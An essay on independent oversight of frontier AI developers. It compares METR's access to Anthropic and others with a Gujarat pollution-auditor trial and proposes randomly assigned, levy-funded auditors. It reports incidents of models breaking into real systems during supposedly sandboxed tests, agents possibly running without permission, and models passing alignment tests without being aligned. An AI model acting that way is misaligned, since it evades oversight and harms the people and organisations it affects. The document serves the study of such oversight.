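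### Checking the paper or the work

The captain could read the checklists or watch the crews. Suppose crews leave a lorry loose on one sailing in twenty but tick the box every time. The captain could then read every checklist in the building without finding a problem. But if the captain turns up unannounced at *n* sailings chosen at random:

chance of seeing at least one loose lorry = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 64% after 20 visits and 95% after 59. It drops to almost nothing if head office tells the crews which day the captain is coming.

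In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that audits tend to move away from examining the work itself, because watching work takes far longer than reading about it. Since the 1980s, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. A large organisation does much more than an auditor can check directly, so the auditor checks the organisation's own controls, such as its procedures, committees and internal records. The organisation learns what auditors look for and produces it. When something goes wrong anyway, people blame the particular auditor or demand more audits, but seldom ask whether auditing works. Power called the results "rituals of verification".

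The adviser who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports is an extreme example. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites another from Japan's nuclear industry. Researchers found that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, serious safety problems had persisted there despite formal compliance.

Power relied on history and interpretation and did not compare similar organisations under different kinds of audit. Checking controls can also be the sensible choice. Nobody could watch every login at an AI developer, but an auditor can test the access controls by trying to get past them.

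### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in India shows what happens when the answers to the four questions change. In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution from the chimneys and drains and reported the results to the state's pollution board, which could order a plant to close. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

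Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- **Random assignment:** The factory no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat fee from a common fund, whatever they reported.
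- **Back-checks:** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

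Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate fall relative to how widely plants' readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

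The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not establish how much each one contributed. But a simple calculation suggests why they would work well in combination. An auditor gains from a false report when:

value of keeping the client > chance of a back-check × penalty for lying

Suppose a factory is worth $500 a year to its auditor, who expects reporting good results to keep the client for five years and reporting bad ones to lose it. Reporting good results is then worth $2,500. If engineers recheck one report in five, the penalty must exceed $12,500 to make lying unprofitable. If auditors are assigned at random, pleasing the client is worth almost nothing, so a modest penalty is enough.

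The trial supports Power's suspicion of audits but not the idea that they must become rituals. Gujarat's auditors already had to measure the pollution itself. Many of their reports were false because the factories hired and paid them, and the reports became much more accurate once that changed. But a particulate reading has a unit and a legal limit, and another engineer can repeat it a few weeks later. Power's argument is stronger where nobody agrees on what to measure.

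Inspecting more often is not enough either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports a related experiment that more than doubled a factory's chance of a government inspection. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections did not find more of them.

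### Who lets the evaluators in?

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

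The comparison with banks makes oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

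Payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment of research acceleration, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and free use. But METR needs access to do this kind of work, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw it. The risk of losing access could therefore influence an evaluator much as repeat business influenced the auditors in Gujarat.

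METR's reports give little sign of this so far. In May, METR (2026) published a detailed criticism of Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a detail that an evaluator wanting to please Anthropic could easily have left out. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

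Even so, nobody has back-checked METR's work. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, but no second team has had the same access to Anthropic's data and published its own answers to the same questions.

### What METR found in October and November

METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment claim in October and its assessment of the company's research acceleration 16 days later, in November, but it had very different access for each.

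Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

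Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company read the draft. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto makes every review published under it weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether the company has suppressed a less favorable one.

The November assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, test scores and the use of AI. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

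Part of the estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests. Outside researchers can argue about this part of the case because METR was able to publish it.

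Readers can't argue about the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public and removed most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't tell which interpretation is right.

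Access to confidential documents still revealed something that no outsider could have found alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

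Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A subpoena would let someone other than Anthropic and METR check the conclusions without publishing secrets that rivals could use.

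### An incident that turned up while preparing for outsiders

The best evidence that outside scrutiny has changed what a developer does comes from Anthropic's search for escaped agents. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models did, and in July it disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

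Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second, using Claude, found no other cases as serious.

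Staff found the gap before METR had examined the transcripts. This is one case, reported by Anthropic itself, and the company might have noticed the gap anyway. But it resembles the effect in Gujarat, where factories cut their pollution because they expected an honest measurement.

### Access at other developers

Developers have given outsiders very different kinds of access:

| Assessment | What the evaluators worked from | Limits on what they could report |
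|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model, some of its written reasoning, and assurances from OpenAI | Longer extracts of reasoning and details of the assurances left out |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Material from the four companies on agents they used internally | Some redactions, almost none important to the conclusions |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
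| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Records of the agents' behaviour over 18 days | No assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or response |

Sato, who works at METR, listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online comment and said that none had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the pilot, which examined whether agents inside the companies could start running without permission. It gives evaluators a rare chance to compare several developers over the same weeks. METR reports that OpenAI also let it test GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June. In November, OpenAI announced on-site work by METR and three other organisations.

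An agreed limit on scope, like the one in the Hugging Face investigation, can protect a developer more than redactions to a finished report, because readers notice a redacted paragraph more easily than a question that nobody asked.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so it is harder to accuse them of wanting a developer's business. The hacking test that led the UK's AI Security Institute to tighten its controls involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking, which shows what the model itself can do, and the model affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute published this result although it embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside a separate report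 from the institute, so readers could compare two investigations of the same events, which is about as close as AI has come to a back-check.

The European Commission, unlike METR, doesn't need a developer's agreement to see documents or test a model.

### A proposal for proper audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed turning these one-off arrangements into a profession. Auditors would check the whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses only internally. They would look for misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

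The proposal grades audits by how much they can establish. At level 1, which matched the best practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At level 2, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach levels 3 and 4. For its November assessment, METR had much of the access that level 2 requires, but it examined only one question.

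The authors deal with all four questions about independence:

- **Choice:** Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- **Payment:** Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and the industry would look urgently for ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
- **Access:** Auditors could examine the inside of a model, its training, the use of computing power and the records of decisions, and could interview staff.
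- **Publication:** The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a model update can make them misleading within days. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. The United States set up a similar body for accountants in 2002, after auditors approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

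The proposal warns against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". But none of its eight main recommendations includes random assignment of auditors, which was central to the reform that worked in Gujarat. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more business if companies adopted the plan.

### Objections to deep access

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another person a thief could trick or bribe. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a digital key and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and treated both attacks as near misses. The attacks show that the risk is reasonable to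 worry about, but a developer can reduce it by keeping its secrets on its own premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and office space.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because evidence of how fast a company is progressing may also help its rivals catch up. Publishing it could make everyone less safe. But a company also has commercial reasons to claim that publishing something is dangerous, so somebody else needs to judge the redactions. METR has done this more than once. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by models, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. It saw an unredacted report again for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). However, METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not have withstood a developer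 trying to game the review.

Qualified people are also scarce. An INPO inspection took 100 to 120 person-weeks if the whole team worked throughout, while METR's November assessment took about 28. INPO examined an entire plant and METR examined a single question, but nuclear inspectors also had decades of experience with a few known types of reactor. Training more auditors will take time. Stricter independence rules would worsen the shortage at first, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them.

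Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants can check a company's profits because they broadly agree on what a profit is, but AI developers make few standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to test those claims. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them.

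The problem Cotra describes limits what even a perfectly independent auditor could achieve, but many useful questions have clear answers. An auditor can establish whether a test finished before managers approved a release, whether a monitor was switched on, and whether the public version of a report matches the private one. It is harder to know whether a model has hidden aims, and secrecy does more damage there because other researchers can't develop better tests from evidence that only a few people see.

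### What voluntary access can't guarantee

Frontier developers now partly meet the condition of independent inspection, and some give outsiders much more access than they did a year ago. Six outsiders can work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, so other companies will find it hard to argue that this is impossible. Publication terms have also improved. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what the team publishes, though it can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

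However, the developer still chooses its evaluators and can withdraw their access. It would be most tempted to do so just before a major launch, and no evaluator has yet had to publish a finding at that point that would stop the release. Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which may make employees cautious. Voluntary access also provides no check on a developer that lets nobody in.

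Governments could fix much of this without waiting for a science of model alignment. They could charge developers a levy, use it to pay evaluators, and have a public body assign the evaluators from an accredited list. There are too few developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but the public body could still use back-checks. If a risk report contained 20 claims that an outsider could test, the body could pick five at random and send a second team to recheck them, without telling the developer or the first team which five.
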